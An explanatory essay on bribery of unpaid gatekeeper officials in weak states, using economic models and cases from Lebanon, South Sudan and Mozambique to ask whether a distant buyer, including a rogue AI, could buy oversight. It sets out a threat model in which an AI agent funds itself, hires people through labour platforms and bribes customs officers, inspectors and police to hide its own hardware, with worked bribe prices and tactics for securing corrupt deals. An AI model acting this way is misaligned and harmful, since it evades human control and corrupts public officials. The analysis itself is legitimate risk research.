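# Bribery of unpaid officials and whether a distant buyer, including an AI system, could purchase a weak state's oversight

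## What gatekeeper officials control and how their pay fails

Bribery is paying a public official to misuse the powers of a post. The officials who matter most for oversight are gatekeeper officials, public employees whose approval, inspection or report stands between an actor and something the law controls. Examples include customs officers who clear containers and clerks who register vehicles. When a state runs out of money, these officials may lose a wage they can live on but keep their legal powers. Residual oversight is the legal powers, offices and staff that such a state still has for noticing and stopping unlawful activity. People who live in these countries often know what it costs to get past an official. It is much less settled whether a buyer with money but no local presence could also pay to get past one, and whether that buyer could be an AI system.

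In December 2021, during Lebanon's financial crisis, L'Orient Today described a driver who had gone several times to the vehicle registration office in Dekwaneh, a suburb north of Beirut, without managing to register a car. The driver had concluded that the paperwork would go through only with the help of a paid "middle-man". A civil servant in another Lebanese office, whom L'Orient Today calls Hiba, described working on a salary that had lost about nine-tenths of its dollar value and without the transport allowance, which the government had stopped paying. Hiba could still get to work only because the office was within walking distance, which it wasn't for most colleagues. Hiba disliked seeing some of them take bribes but "understood" those with children or high travel costs.

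Arrests later shut the Dekwaneh office for six months. When it reopened, police officers took over the desks and registered 206 cars on the first day, according to LBCI's *The RTA's reopening raises questions about corruption in Lebanon's public sector*. The power to register a car belongs to the post, so whoever holds the post can use that power or sell it.

### What an official can sell

One thing officials sell is silence, meaning that they take bribes not to inspect, record or report. The best measurements come from *Corruption and firm behavior* (Sequeira and Djankov, 2014), for which eight clearing agents logged the bribes they paid on 1,300 randomly chosen shipments through the ports of Maputo in Mozambique and Durban in South Africa. Clearing agents are private firms that importers there must by law use to deal with customs. Customs officers at Maputo took bribes to help importers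 evade tariffs, by recording less cargo than had arrived, a lower price, or a product category with a lower duty. The bribe was often only 0.2% of the duty due. Even so, *On the Waterfront*, an early version of the study by Sequeira and Djankov, estimated that bribes could add 600% to a port official's monthly salary.

Licensing offices sell bought permits, which are genuine licences, registrations or clearances issued for a bribe, so a later check against the state's records will confirm them. Sequeira and Djankov cite an experiment on driving licences in India, by Bertrand and colleagues, in which officials undermined the rules on who could get a licence. Bulawayo24 reported that residents in Zimbabwe make back-door payments for number plates, driving licences and passports, and make them more often as the currency loses value.

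Police and soldiers at roadblocks sell physical passage. Researchers at the Danish Institute for International Studies (DIIS) mapped 319 checkpoints along South Sudan's roads and rivers. According to DIIS's *Checkpoint ‘taxes’ make South Sudan one of the most expensive places*, a truck driver going from Juba, the capital, to the northern town of Bentiu passes 80 of them and pays about $21 at each, so the payments for a return trip come to more than $3,000. One soldier, whose monthly salary was worth $3, told the researchers that a good day at the checkpoint brought in $25.

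### Collusive and extortive bribes

A collusive bribe is a payment for something the payer is not entitled to, and both sides gain from it. An extortive bribe is a payment an official demands for something the payer is already entitled to.

Customs officers at Maputo took both kinds of bribe. Mozambican importers owed duty, and they colluded with officers to evade most of it and split what the treasury lost. A South African firm moving goods through Maputo owed Mozambique no duty, only a refundable bond to cover the 83 kilometres its cargo travelled on Mozambican soil. The officer could threaten to raise the bond by disputing the price or size of the shipment, and the firm paid a bribe to prevent this. South African importers with a higher risk of extortion were willing to haul their goods an extra 319 kilometres on average to avoid the port.

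An actor with something to hide needs collusive bribery, in which an official skips an inspection or grants a licence that the actor could not lawfully get. Extortion is weaker evidence that officials would agree to this than it looks. An official who demands a bribe from a driver over a legitimate registration has shown a willingness to take money, but the resulting record is lawful and nobody will have cause to reopen it. Letting an illegal shipment through is riskier for the official because somebody may later find it.

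Most of what is known about bribery concerns extortion, because its victims complain. A firm that bribed an official to clear forbidden cargo would keep quiet. In November 2026 India's Central Bureau of Investigation arrested a plant-quarantine official at the port of Visakhapatnam who had allegedly demanded 100,000 rupees, through an intermediary, to clear a firm's containers. Investigators laid the trap after a complaint, according to IANS's *CBI arrests Plant Quarantine official, middleman in Rs 1 lakh bribery case* (2026).

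Existing research does not fill this gap. Bensassi and Jarreau (2019) count only a handful of empirical papers that try to analyze how bribes work. Gans-Morse, Borges and colleagues (2018), in *Reducing bureaucratic corruption*, reviewed 260 studies and found the evidence too thin to assess remedies for particular types of bribe. The Maputo data include collusion, but the analysis leaves out smuggling, the case that matters most here. The clearing agents noted which containers held smuggled goods, and Sequeira and Djankov excluded those containers because there were so few. The remaining collusion is mostly tax evasion on lawful products.

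Authors also use the label differently. Sequeira and Djankov count a payment to jump the queue as collusive because both sides gain from it. Under the definitions above, the driver at Dekwaneh was entitled to the registration, so a demand for money to process it would be extortive. Sequeira and Djankov's finding that bribes were paid on 53% of tracked shipments at Maputo therefore covers very different kinds of payment, and it isn't the share of officers who would clear contraband.

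Still, there is some reason to think officials who extort will also collude. Bensassi and Jarreau describe another of Sequeira's studies, in which bribes to customs agents fell after a tariff cut and some evidence suggested a shift from collusive to extortive bribes. Once importers had less duty to evade, officers apparently found other ways to charge them. Sequeira and Djankov also sent observers to shadow some of the clearing agents, who then reported about 15% fewer bribes. The drop was smaller when the bribe was for evading tariffs. They guess that officials feel less shame about asking for a bribe when the payer also benefits.

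### How pay fails

Pay collapse is a large loss of officials' real income through inflation, unpaid months, partial payment or theft of wages. South Sudan has had the first three, and its civil servants allege that wages have also been stolen.

Inflation reduces what a salary can buy even when the amount paid stays the same. The checkpoint soldier whose monthly pay was worth $3 earned 1,500 South Sudanese pounds, a rate set in 2011, when it was worth about $200. By April 2017, according to Veuillet's *Serving a state that couldn't pay*, a director's monthly salary bought one 20-kilogram bag of rice and a 10-kilogram bag of beans, and an administrative officer's barely covered two kilograms of rice. Prices surged again in 2024, when inflation reached 600% (Small Arms Survey, 2025). Salaries can also lose their value slowly and without a war. *Low salaries, the culture of per diems and corruption*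 (Chêne, 2009) cites a World Bank finding that the average public wage in Zambia in 1991 was worth less than a quarter of its 1975 value.

Arrears are months in which officials receive no pay. By early 2025, South Sudan's public servants had gone 14 months without pay, after damage to the country's main oil pipeline cut off most government revenue (Pospisil 2025, *South Sudan*). In Jonglei state, the gap in pay exceeded two years.

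When pay does arrive, it is often partial. The Jonglei workers eventually received one month's salary, which a local activist called "simply not enough" in Radio Tamazuj's *Jonglei civil servants receive first salary after two-year delay*. Money the government has released may also fail to reach anyone. An activist interviewed in *Civil servants still await salaries despite government payment directive* (Lasuba, 2026) said that in October 2026, after a directive to pay civil servants through commercial banks, some queued for hours and went home with nothing.

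Theft of wages by superiors is the hardest kind of pay failure to prove. Civil servants from Akobo county, who normally collected their pay in the state capital, objected when the state moved payment to a town they considered unsafe to reach. One of them called this a way of "embezzling our money" in Radio Tamazuj's *Akobo civil servants miss out on salary payment exercise*. The state's information minister admitted that they had not received their salaries but blamed insecurity, so the claim of embezzlement remains unproven.

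Superiors can also take a cut of the bribes. A checkpoint commander told the DIIS researchers that commanders hand over part of the takings every week "to retain your duty post". This is organised corruption, in which superiors direct the bribe-taking and set quotas or take a share. Some of the money an official collects therefore doesn't supplement a salary. A milder form exists in Pakistan, where Aman-Rana, Minaudier and Sukhtankar (2023), in *Informal Fiscal Systems in Developing Countries*, found that the state expects local officials to cover gaps in the funding of public services, and that officials do so partly out of bribes. Officials in that position have a reason to take bribes even when their salaries arrive.

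The effect of lost pay is hard to isolate. In South Sudan, for example, war, inflation and arrears overlapped, and any of them might have changed how officials behaved. Researchers therefore look for a pay change that affected one group of officials but not a similar one. They usually use a method called difference-in-differences, which compares how behaviour changed in the two groups.

### Why unpaid officials stay in post

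People mostly stayed in jobs that paid two kilograms of rice. Veuillet, a political sociologist, spent 22 months doing fieldwork in South Sudan and followed six civil servants in the state of Western Equatoria between 2017 and 2022. They survived by farming, trading or renting out property, but kept going to the office. The job brought status and invitations to workshops run by aid organisations, which paid a daily allowance. It also let them do favours, which they could later turn into goods or credit. They hoped for a working state that would one day pay them again, and few had other options. Chêne lists similar attractions in other poor countries, including housing, job security and health insurance.

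Six middle-ranking administrators are a small group, and Veuillet does not present them as customs officers or police. Pospisil found that officials across the public sector behaved in different ways. Some, "particularly those in uniform", treated the post as a licence to extort. Others came in for a few hours two or three times a week and earned money elsewhere without resigning. A third group kept running hospitals and schools without pay. An unpaid official may therefore be open to bribery, absent or honest, and one cannot tell which from the missing salary alone. Officials' reasons for staying keep them in posts where they have power to sell, but those who value the status of the post and expect back pay also have something to lose by selling it.

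### Oversight that is missing and oversight that is for sale

A weak state may fail to stop an activity because nobody has the equipment to detect it, no inspector visits, or no law covers it. In South Sudan, the institutions meant to hold government to account spent 4% of their approved budget, according to World Bank data in Radio Tamazuj's *A budget on paper, hardship on the ground*. An actor who wants to escape the notice of an office like that does not need to bribe it.

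Other parts of the same state can detect problems. Sudans Post's *South Sudan intercepts 20 trucks carrying contaminated maize at border* (2026) reports that in March 2026, during a routine inspection, inspectors from the South Sudan National Bureau of Standards stopped more than 20 trucks of contaminated maize at Nimule, the main crossing from Uganda. A cabinet minister had earlier urged the bureau to end its officials' part in corrupt practices and the relabelling of food, according to The Radio Community's *NBS call for a rigorous check to stop the imports*. *Bureau of Standards claims border officials undermine its work* (Daniel, 2022) reports the bureau director's complaint that influential people interfered with checks before customs clearance. A bribe is worth paying only where oversight works and can be stopped with money or pressure, and if the complaints are right, the bureau's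 oversight meets both conditions.

When pay collapses, staff may drift away until an office can no longer catch offenders it could once have caught. Offenders then have no need to pay officials to stay silent. Anyone who needs a genuine permit, however, still needs an official who is at work and willing to sign it.

The driver at Dekwaneh could walk up to the counter, but a remote buyer pays for an official act without being in the country or known to the official. Such a buyer would probably need a broker, a local intermediary who connects payer and official and vouches for each to the other. The buyer could be a person, a company or an AI agent, which is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks using software tools, accounts or money, perhaps on somebody's instructions. A rogue AI, which is an AI system that pursues aims its developer and operator have not authorised and is outside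 their control, would be paying on its own behalf.

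## The case that a distant buyer could purchase silence and permits

An official who takes a bribe risks losing the post, so the less the post is worth, the smaller the bribe needed to justify the risk. When pay collapses, posts are worth less, and the bribe needed to buy an official's silence or signature should shrink. A buyer abroad would then need only a modest sum and somebody local to deliver it, and an AI agent might find both. Economists worked out the early steps of this argument decades ago, but the steps about AI are recent and much less developed.

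### What an official risks by taking a bribe

The reasoning goes back to Becker and Stigler's *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers* (1974). Aidt's *Economic Analysis of Corruption* quotes their advice that governments "raise the salaries of enforcers above what they could get elsewhere". A dismissed enforcer loses the difference between the two salaries every month for as long as the job would have lasted, so one who could earn the same elsewhere loses nothing. Economists call pay high enough to deter bribery an efficiency wage.

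To put a price on this, suppose someone offers an official a single bribe of b dollars. With probability p, the state finds out, dismisses the official and imposes a fine F. The post pays w a month, plus regular unofficial income of r a month, which may include routine bribes, gifts and allowances. The official could earn v a month elsewhere. Dismissal therefore costs the official w + r − v a month, starting the month after.

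People care less about a loss the further off it is, and the monthly discount factor δ measures how much less. If δ is 0.98, the official values a dollar next month at 98 cents today, a dollar the month after at about 96 cents, and so on. That endless series adds up to δ/(1−δ), which is 49. Losing a dollar a month for good is then as bad as losing $49 today. The full cost of dismissal is the fine plus 49 times the monthly loss, and the official faces it with probability p. So the official refuses the bribe when

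b ≤ p[F + (δ/(1−δ))(w + r − v)]

The right-hand side is the official's price, the sum a bribe must exceed. When it is zero or negative, any bribe is enough, because the official has nothing to lose by accepting.

This price applies only to officials who care solely about money. Aidt assumes that some officials are honest and never sell, while the rest sell whenever it pays. Aidt's condition covers a single period and assumes that an official who gets caught also forfeits the bribe. Adding forfeiture to the formula above would raise the price by about 5% if the risk of dismissal were 5%.

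### The price before and after a collapse

The figures in this table are illustrations, not measurements. They assume a 5% chance of dismissal, no fine and a discount factor of 0.98.

| Situation | Monthly pay (w) | Unofficial income (r) | Outside income (v) | Price of one bribe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the collapse | $1,000 | $0 | $400 | $1,470 |
| After it, with no unofficial income | $100 | $0 | $250 | $0 |
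| After it, with unofficial income | $100 | $300 | $250 | about $368 |

Before the collapse, the post pays $600 a month more than the official could earn elsewhere. Losing that for good is as bad as losing $29,400 today, and 5% of $29,400 is $1,470.

The collapse cuts pay to $100. It also hurts the rest of the economy, so outside income falls to $250. An official who lives on the salary alone would be $150 a month better off leaving, so the threat of dismissal doesn't deter them. With $300 of unofficial income, the post is again worth $150 a month more than the alternative, and the price is about $368.

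The last row is probably the most realistic, because officials in South Sudan mostly stayed in posts that barely paid. In that row the post brings in $400 a month, of which $300 is unofficial. So after a collapse the post is worth keeping mainly for its bribes, and very little of what the official could lose comes from the state. Some of r can be innocent, such as the workshop allowances that Veuillet describes, but an official would be just as sorry to lose it. The formula leaves out the hope of back pay, which would also raise the price.

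Pensions can also deter bribery. Aidt describes Becker and Stigler's scheme, in which officials post a bond when they join, earn a premium equal to the interest on it, and receive a pension worth as much as the bond when they retire. Anyone caught taking bribes loses the job and the pension. Inflation that destroys the value of salaries can do the same to pensions, and then the threat of losing either no longer deters officials.

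The price depends heavily on quantities that are hard to measure. If bribery investigators are also unpaid and the chance of dismissal falls from 5% to 1%, the price drops from $368 to about $74. It also falls if the official expects to move on soon. *Corruption Dynamics* (Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2012) cites an average tenure of sixteen months for block development officers in the Indian state of Gujarat. With that turnover, the price would be about $85, assuming the extra income ends with the posting. A credible $5,000 fine would raise the price by $250 at a 5% risk.

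A wealthy buyer could afford even the price before the collapse. Under the same assumptions, the state would have to pay an official about $4,480 a month, more than four times the original salary, to make them refuse $10,000. Van Rijckeghem and Weder (1997), in *Corruption and the Rate of Temptation*, note that wage levels are of secondary importance in models of this type because potential bribes dwarf wages. On this reasoning, pay collapse lowers the price of officials who could already be bought, rather than making incorruptible officials corruptible. The lower price matters most to a buyer who has little money or needs many officials. Twenty purchasable officials would cost $29,400 before the collapse in the table and about $7,350 after it.

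These prices are minimums, and an official may hold out for more. In Aidt's model, the official has all the bargaining power and takes the payer's whole gain, minus the payer's expected penalty. But the customs officers at Maputo settled for far less than importers saved. Aidt also includes a cost of secrecy, so only part of what the payer spends reaches the official. If a broker kept half, an official with a price of $368 would cost the buyer about $735, which almost anybody with a serious reason to pay could still afford.

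### Why officials protect a corrupt post

The term r comes from Niehaus and Sukhtankar. Earlier work on dismissal focused on the lawful pay an official would lose. In Niehaus and Sukhtankar's model, an official who gets caught also loses everything they could have stolen later, so the prospect of future theft is a reason to be careful today. They call this the golden goose effect.

They tested it in Orissa, a state in eastern India, on a programme that entitles every rural household to up to 100 days of paid work a year. Local officials reported the days worked, and many reported days that nobody had worked and pocketed the wages. In May 2007 the state raised the daily wage from 55 to 70 rupees, so officials could steal more for each invented day. About 30% of the projects paid by output instead, and the increase did not apply to them. Officials who considered only the present had no reason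 to change how much they stole from those projects.

Niehaus and Sukhtankar compared the official records with interviews of the households named in them. They found that theft from the output-based projects fell, both in itself and relative to the neighbouring state of Andhra Pradesh, where the daily wage had not changed. This fits the idea that officials became more careful because they expected to gain more in the future. By a rough calculation, theft rose 64% less than it would have if the wage increase had been temporary. Some of the estimates are imprecise, and Niehaus and Sukhtankar advise caution about the size of the effect.

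The officials in Orissa were embezzling, not selling approvals, and their pay had not collapsed, but the study still gives good reason to keep r in the formula. It also raises a difficulty for the claim that losing pay makes officials cheap to bribe. Niehaus and Sukhtankar put these officials' illicit earnings at between 150 and 1,100 times their wages. An official with that much illicit income would hardly notice losing the salary, and the price of a bribe would hardly change. Losing pay lowers the price substantially only where unofficial income is modest.

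A government that suppresses routine bribes without restoring pay could make its officials cheaper for a buyer who wants something worse. Niehaus and Sukhtankar point out that when punishment reduces officials' future illicit income, it also gives them less reason to protect their jobs. Suppose a campaign against petty extortion halves the $300 in the last row of the table. The post is then worth only what the official could earn elsewhere, and the price falls to zero.

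Organised corruption can have the same effect. If a superior takes half of the $300, the official again has nothing to lose. But a superior who relies on income from a checkpoint might punish a subordinate for a side deal that could draw attention to it. That would make dismissal more likely, and the price would rise again if the official still had something to lose.

### Officials who feel cheated

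The price formula assumes that officials only weigh gains against costs. The fair-wage hypothesis, which the economists Akerlof and Yellen formalised in 1990, also accounts for their sense of fairness. Foltz and Opoku-Agyemang compare the two theories in *Do Higher Salaries Lower Petty Corruption?*. In their version of the fair-wage model, an official whose salary reaches the level they consider fair puts no effort into collecting bribes. An official whose pay is below that level, as can happen when pay collapses, weighs the gains from bribes against the costs in the usual way.

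In a related theory, people judge their income against a target and mind falling short of it more than they enjoy exceeding it. Suppose an official once earned $1,000 a month and now gets $400. If the old salary is still the target, the official is $600 short, and bribes are worth more to this official than to someone who never had such a salary. The effect would fade if the official came to accept a lower standard of living, and Foltz and Opoku-Agyemang note that such targets can change over time.

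The most basic reason to take a bribe is the need for income, which has little to do with fairness. *Money matters*, an article on public-sector wages and corruption, describes a "logic of survival" in which a person who cannot live on the official wage has to find other income. That income need not come from bribes, and an official who earns it only by other means, such as selling vegetables, is no use to a buyer.

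Van Rijckeghem and Weder argue that unrealistically low wages can also lead a society to condone bribery. People then cooperate less with law enforcement, and the chance of detection falls. Hiba's sympathy for bribe-taking colleagues in Lebanon seems to be an example. In the price formula, this tolerance lowers p while the collapse lowers w. If the chance of dismissal fell to 1%, the price would drop from $1,470 before the collapse to about $74 after it.

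Theories of corruption disagree about how readily officials take bribes and how they respond to the risk of detection, both of which matter to a buyer. *Bureaucratic Corruption and the Rate of Temptation* (Van Rijckeghem and Weder, 2002) explains that in the fair-wage model, officials who feel fairly treated may pass up bribes even when taking them would pay. At any given wage, they commit fewer corrupt acts than officials who take whatever they can. In the same model, a higher chance of detection even goes with more corruption, presumably because officials who expect to lose some of their takings have to collect more to reach the same income.

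Nobody has settled which theory is right, and Van Rijckeghem and Weder's own tests in 1997 were inconclusive. The question matters less for an official whose pay has just collapsed, because both theories predict more willingness to take bribes. They differ once routine bribes have brought the official's income back to a tolerable level. A calculating official would still accept a stranger's offer if it were large enough, while one who only wanted a fair income might turn it down.

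### Officials who leave

Low pay also affects who holds the posts. In *Taxes and Bribery*, Besley and McLaren (1993) modelled three levels of pay for tax inspectors, assuming the government cannot tell which of them are honest when it hires them. A reservation wage matches what an inspector could earn elsewhere, and an efficiency wage is high enough to deter bribery. A capitulation wage is below the reservation wage, so only dishonest people take the job.

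A government might choose to pay inspectors this little, a policy known as capitulation wages. Aidt explains that if few firms owe tax and most potential inspectors are corruptible, the treasury can end up with more money by letting inspectors take bribes and collecting revenue only when it catches them. Aidt thinks the extremely low pay in many developing countries suggests that capitulation wages are common.

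A collapse in pay can turn an ordinary salary into a capitulation wage without anyone intending it. In the example above, an official who takes no bribes loses $150 a month by staying, while one who takes $300 in bribes gains $150. If officials choose whichever option pays more, the honest ones leave, and a buyer who approaches the office a few years later finds mostly people willing to sell.

This step is weaker than the ones before it. Besley and McLaren modelled recruitment, whereas a collapse affects officials who had already joined on different terms. The sorting was also incomplete in South Sudan, where some honest civil servants stayed. But a buyer doesn't need every official to take bribes. If one official in five would sell, independently of the others, and any of five officials could sign a permit, the chance that at least one is willing is about two in three. The buyer would still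 have to find that official, and each approach to the wrong one carries a risk.

### Adding an AI buyer

The argument so far applies to any buyer with money. The easier AI case to imagine is an agent working for a person or company. The person or company supplies the money and the aim, and the agent searches, translates, sends messages and makes payments. Foreign bribery could then take less work, and the agent's owner would remain legally responsible.

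A rogue AI would need money of its own. In a November 2024 article on what it called rogue replication, METR, an organisation that assesses risks from advanced AI systems, argued that rogue AI agents could earn money and obtain computing power without legal standing. The argument was about future systems, and AI agents were far less capable then than they are now.

METR has since examined systems in use at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concluded that agents inside these companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made it very hard to shut down. METR expected a deployment that was very hard to shut down to become substantially more plausible within months. The assessment covered agents inside AI companies, so it leaves open how well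 a rogue agent could support itself financially outside one.

A distant buyer with money still needs someone to deliver a cash bribe. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, argues that AI agents can already act in the physical world by hiring people through online labour platforms. An agent with a payment card and login details can post a job, message the worker and pay at the end. Krook's main example is RentAHuman, a website that lets AI agents advertise tasks for people. Tasks listed there have included taking photographs, attending meetings in person and assessing the quality of a high school in Haiti.

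One agent on the site requested that someone meet its owner outside a club in Barcelona with a cold Pepsi. Krook acknowledges that the site is opaque, some users call it a scam, and others seem to use it as a joke. Krook considers it a prototype that shows people can build such a system and that its risks deserve attention.

Krook then considers tasks that form part of a crime. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to make a lot of money, and the agent sets up an illegal pyramid scheme, hiring people to establish the company and organise its meetings. The user did not want a crime, and some of the workers may not realise they are part of one. English law can treat a person who unknowingly carries out somebody else's crime as an "innocent agent", who is not guilty of it. The AI cannot be guilty either, because the law does not recognise it as a person. Krook examines five scenarios, each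 involving a user, an AI agent, a developer and a hired worker, and finds only one of these twenty parties clearly liable.

In Aidt's model, a payer who fears punishment offers less. A rogue AI cannot go to prison, so it might offer more than a human buyer with the same amount to gain, although it could still lose its money or the computers it runs on. The people it hires are easier to punish. Krook points out that when nobody can identify the user, the hired worker may be the only person the police can find, which gives them a strong incentive to hold that worker responsible. A broker who understood this risk would charge more to take it on.

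Someone who delivers a document may not know what it is for, but a customs officer who takes money to ignore a container knows that this is a breach of duty, whoever is paying, so the innocent-agent argument does not extend to the officer. The officer need not know that the buyer is an AI. Not knowing might make the deal easier, because an official who would refuse a machine could accept what looks like an ordinary bribe from an importer.

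### Which officials an AI system might need

A rogue AI running entirely on rented computers might never need a customs officer, but the companies it rented from could cut it off. METR found that rogue deployments were not yet hard to shut down, which is one reason such a system might want its own equipment in a place where nobody was looking for it. To set that up, it would have to deal with gatekeeper officials.

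Customs officers would matter if the buyer imported computing hardware or controlled materials. Registrars record companies and their owners. Inspectors of buildings, electrical installations and laboratories could notice that a site did not match its paperwork. Financial supervisors license firms that move money and receive reports of unusual payments. Telecommunications regulators control some equipment and connections. Local police would decide whether to visit if a neighbour or an employee complained.

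Many of these dealings would not require a bribe. Registering a company or connecting a building to the grid is lawful and routine, and an applicant with acceptable papers could apply normally. The buyer would need to bribe only the officials who are still at work and would otherwise refuse, or would notice something and report it. A weak state may have few such officials, which would leave the buyer with fewer people to pay and fewer who could reveal the bribes.

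### Which steps rest on published arguments

The economics is the best-supported part of this case. Economists have written about the link between dismissal and bribery since 1974, and Niehaus and Sukhtankar found evidence that officials care about future illicit income. But studies disagree on whether officials take more bribes when they earn less. Foltz and Opoku-Agyemang found that Ghanaian police took larger bribes after their salaries doubled.

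Applying capitulation wages to a sudden collapse in pay is an inference. Besley and McLaren analysed pay that a government chooses, and Aidt extended the idea to governments that routinely pay very little. Neither analysis dealt with officials who had earned a decent salary until inflation made it worthless.

The AI steps combine separate arguments from METR and Krook. METR wrote about agents acquiring money and computing power, and Krook wrote about agents hiring people. Krook mentions bribery only as one of the offences for which British law reaches companies abroad, and doesn't discuss paying officials. The idea that an agent could use a hired worker to bribe an official, and the list of officials it might need, are therefore inferences. They are not far-fetched, since a hired worker can do most things a person can. But a customs officer in Nimule would not necessarily trust someone who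 takes simple errands, such as delivering a Pepsi to a stranger in Barcelona.

The price formula also treats the bribe as money in hand, but an official dealing with a remote buyer may have only a promise passed on by an intermediary. An official who had to act before being paid, and expected such promises to be kept half the time, would want $735 instead of $368. An official who did not believe the promise at all would not accept any promised amount.

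## The case that money alone would not be enough

A bribe buys a promise that no court will enforce. People who doubt that a distant buyer could purchase an official's silence or signature can accept that officials take smaller bribes when their pay collapses. They object that a corrupt deal requires more than the bribe, and that the rest is much harder for a stranger to arrange than for a local.

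Besides the bribe itself, a corrupt deal has what economists call transaction costs, which are the costs of finding a partner, agreeing on terms and making sure the partner keeps to them. Lambsdorff (2009), in *Making corrupt deals*, argues that these costs differ from those of legal deals, because the partners have to hide what they are doing and end up with damaging information about each other.

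### Making a deal stick without a court

Payment and service rarely happen at the same time. If the buyer pays first, the official can keep the money and do nothing, and if the official acts first, the buyer can refuse to pay. Neither can sue, and going to the police would mean confessing. Lambsdorff and Teksoz (2002), in *Corrupt Relational Contracting*, add that an official may change their mind or move to another post before delivering.

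Repetition is the most common remedy. Take the official from the last row of the earlier table, who needs about $368 to run the risk of one favour. Suppose a buyer pays at the start of every month and stops for good if the official fails to deliver. An official who cheats keeps one payment and avoids the risk, but gives up all the later payments. Let x be what a dollar promised for next month is worth to the official today, allowing for impatience, the 5% risk of dismissal and the chance that the buyer disappears. Delivering beats cheating when the monthly payment B satisfies

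B ≥ $368/x

If the buyer is certain to continue, x is 0.98 × 0.95, or about 0.93, and $395 a month is enough. If the official thinks there is an even chance each month that the buyer will vanish, x halves and the payment must be about $790. In a one-off deal x is zero, so no advance payment of any size gives a calculating official a reason to deliver.

Partners can also use a hostage, which in this literature means something valuable that one side hands over and loses if it breaks the deal. Officials often ask for part of the bribe in advance for this reason. But Lambsdorff and Teksoz point out that someone holding a large enough hostage may prefer to keep it and break the deal.

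Brokers also help because they know which officials will take bribes and can watch whether they deliver. This gives officials a reason to earn a reputation as an "honest bribee", according to *Corrupt Transactions*, the University of Göttingen's background paper for a 2002 workshop.

Lambsdorff and Teksoz argue that most corrupt deals grow out of lawful relationships, such as business ties, party membership or friendship. People who already depend on each other can punish a cheat by ending the relationship. This threat does not always prevent betrayal. In the early 1990s, the director of a bank branch in Potsdam, Germany, wanted a city-owned building site. The director's tennis partner was the city official responsible for construction. The bank got the site ahead of a competitor and received a building permit before the usual procedures were finished, while the official got an option to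 buy a mansion well below the market price. Then the mayor reassigned city staff, and the bank's senior management cancelled the option. Years later, friends of the official produced tapes that incriminated the banker, who retaliated by revealing the deal. The official lost the post in 1998, while the banker was serving 30 months in prison.

Those two were friends in the same city. A remote buyer has no history with the official, who has no particular reason to expect further business. The buyer may also have nothing in the country that an official could hold or harm, such as a shop, a licence or a family. Officials trust a broker's word because the broker will be back next week, but a broker who has never met the buyer can vouch only for money already received. An official who knew the buyer was a rogue AI would have even less reason to trust it, because it could abandon one name and start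 again under another.

A buyer with money could still acquire some of what a stranger lacks. Repeated payments need not be much larger than a single bribe once the official expects them to continue, and a company that has imported goods lawfully for years is no longer a stranger. The buyer could also hire a broker. *Strategic analysis of petty corruption with an intermediary*, by Lambert-Mogiliansky, Majumdar and Radner, models a broker who undertakes, for a fee, to obtain every approval an applicant needs.

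A state in trouble may even produce more brokers. The Göttingen paper cites research by Fjeldstad and Tungodden on Tanzania, where the government dismissed customs officers in a crackdown on corruption. Some of them came back as middlemen, and corruption rose back towards its original level.

A broker gives the official someone familiar to deal with, but the buyer then has to trust the broker as well as the official. If the official did nothing, it would be hard for a buyer abroad to tell whether he had taken the money or the broker had never passed it on. Paying more wouldn't solve this, since a dishonest broker would just keep more.

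### Silence has to be paid for again

An official signs a permit once but must stay silent month after month, so a buyer has to keep paying for silence. If each month of silence carried the same 5% risk of dismissal as the single favour, the official would need at least $368 a month, or about $4,400 a year. More seriously, the arrangement would have only about a 54% chance of lasting a whole year without exposure.

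An official can also raise the price after the first bribe. Choi and Thum's *The Economics of Repeated Extortion* (1998) models an official who sells an entrepreneur a licence and later demands a second payment to renew it. In between, the entrepreneur spends an unrecoverable sum K on setting up the business. Refusing the second demand would not bring K back, so the entrepreneur will pay anything up to what the business can still earn. Entrepreneurs expect this, so the official has to set a low first price to attract them. Unless K is very large, the second demand exceeds the first by exactly K. A low first bribe may therefore be a discount that the official intends to recover later.

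Choi and Thum give the example of Gulf Oil, which had invested $200 million in South Korea by 1966, when the ruling party asked it for $1 million towards an election campaign. Four years later the party asked for $10 million.

Gulf had a lawful business. Someone hiding an unlawful one is in a weaker position, because the official also knows a secret that other people might pay for. Lambsdorff and Teksoz write that corrupt partners depend on each other long after the deal is done, which can lead to hush money. But the official usually has more to lose, because exposure would end a career, so the payer tends to gain the upper hand.

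A collapse in pay weakens that hold. An official whose post is worth little loses little by talking, so the same collapse that makes the first bribe cheaper also makes a later threat to talk more believable. Lambsdorff and Teksoz describe the case of Vladimiro Montesinos, Peru's former intelligence chief, who was in prison accused of bribery, arms smuggling and other offences when he reportedly demanded $700,000 from an electoral official to keep quiet about vote rigging. Lambsdorff and Teksoz doubt he would have made the threat while still in power, when exposure would have hurt him as much as the official. The threat failed because a lawyer on the official's staff made it public.

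When a bribed official is replaced, the successor owes the buyer nothing. At the sixteen-month average tenure that Niehaus and Sukhtankar cite for Gujarat, a buyer who needed three years of silence would have to win over two or three officials in succession. In Choi and Thum's model, an official who may soon be replaced by another corrupt one also gives a smaller initial discount, because the successor may collect the second payment.

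A well-funded buyer could ignore much of this and treat $4,400 a year as overhead. The buyer could also invest less in the country. Choi and Thum's entrepreneurs protect themselves with a "fly-by-night" strategy, choosing a way of working that costs less to set up but more to run, so that they can leave when the official makes a second demand. The official cannot tell which entrepreneurs are able to leave, and responds by making unpredictable demands.

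How much this helps depends on what the buyer wants to hide. Someone who needs an inspector to ignore one shipment can leave before the inspector demands a larger bribe. A building full of computers is harder to move, and an AI system that wanted its own equipment would be making the kind of unrecoverable investment that lets the official in Choi and Thum's paper demand more.

### Several offices, several prices

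An unlawful import may have to get past customs, a standards inspector and the police. Shleifer and Vishny's *Corruption* (1993) is the classic account of what happens when a weak government does not control its agencies and each sets its own bribes. Corruption becomes very high, and buyers suffer too.

Let P be the total a buyer has to pay in bribes, on a scale where 1 is the most any buyer would pay. Suppose the share of would-be buyers who go ahead is Q = 1 − P. If one official sells all the approvals, that official collects P(1 − P), which is highest when P is one half. Half of the would-be buyers then go ahead.

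Now suppose that n officials each control one approval, that a buyer needs all of them, and that each official sets a price without consulting the others. An official who raises the price slightly gains a little from each buyer who stays, and there are Q of those. The official also loses the whole bribe, p, from each buyer who gives up. With this demand, the gain and the loss balance when p = Q, which is the same as p = 1 − P. All n officials are in the same position, so the total is P = n(1 − P), which gives

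P = n/(n + 1) and Q = 1/(n + 1)

The table shows the result if the keenest buyer would pay $100,000.

| Independent officials | Each charges | Total price | Share of buyers who go ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50,000 | $50,000 | 50% |
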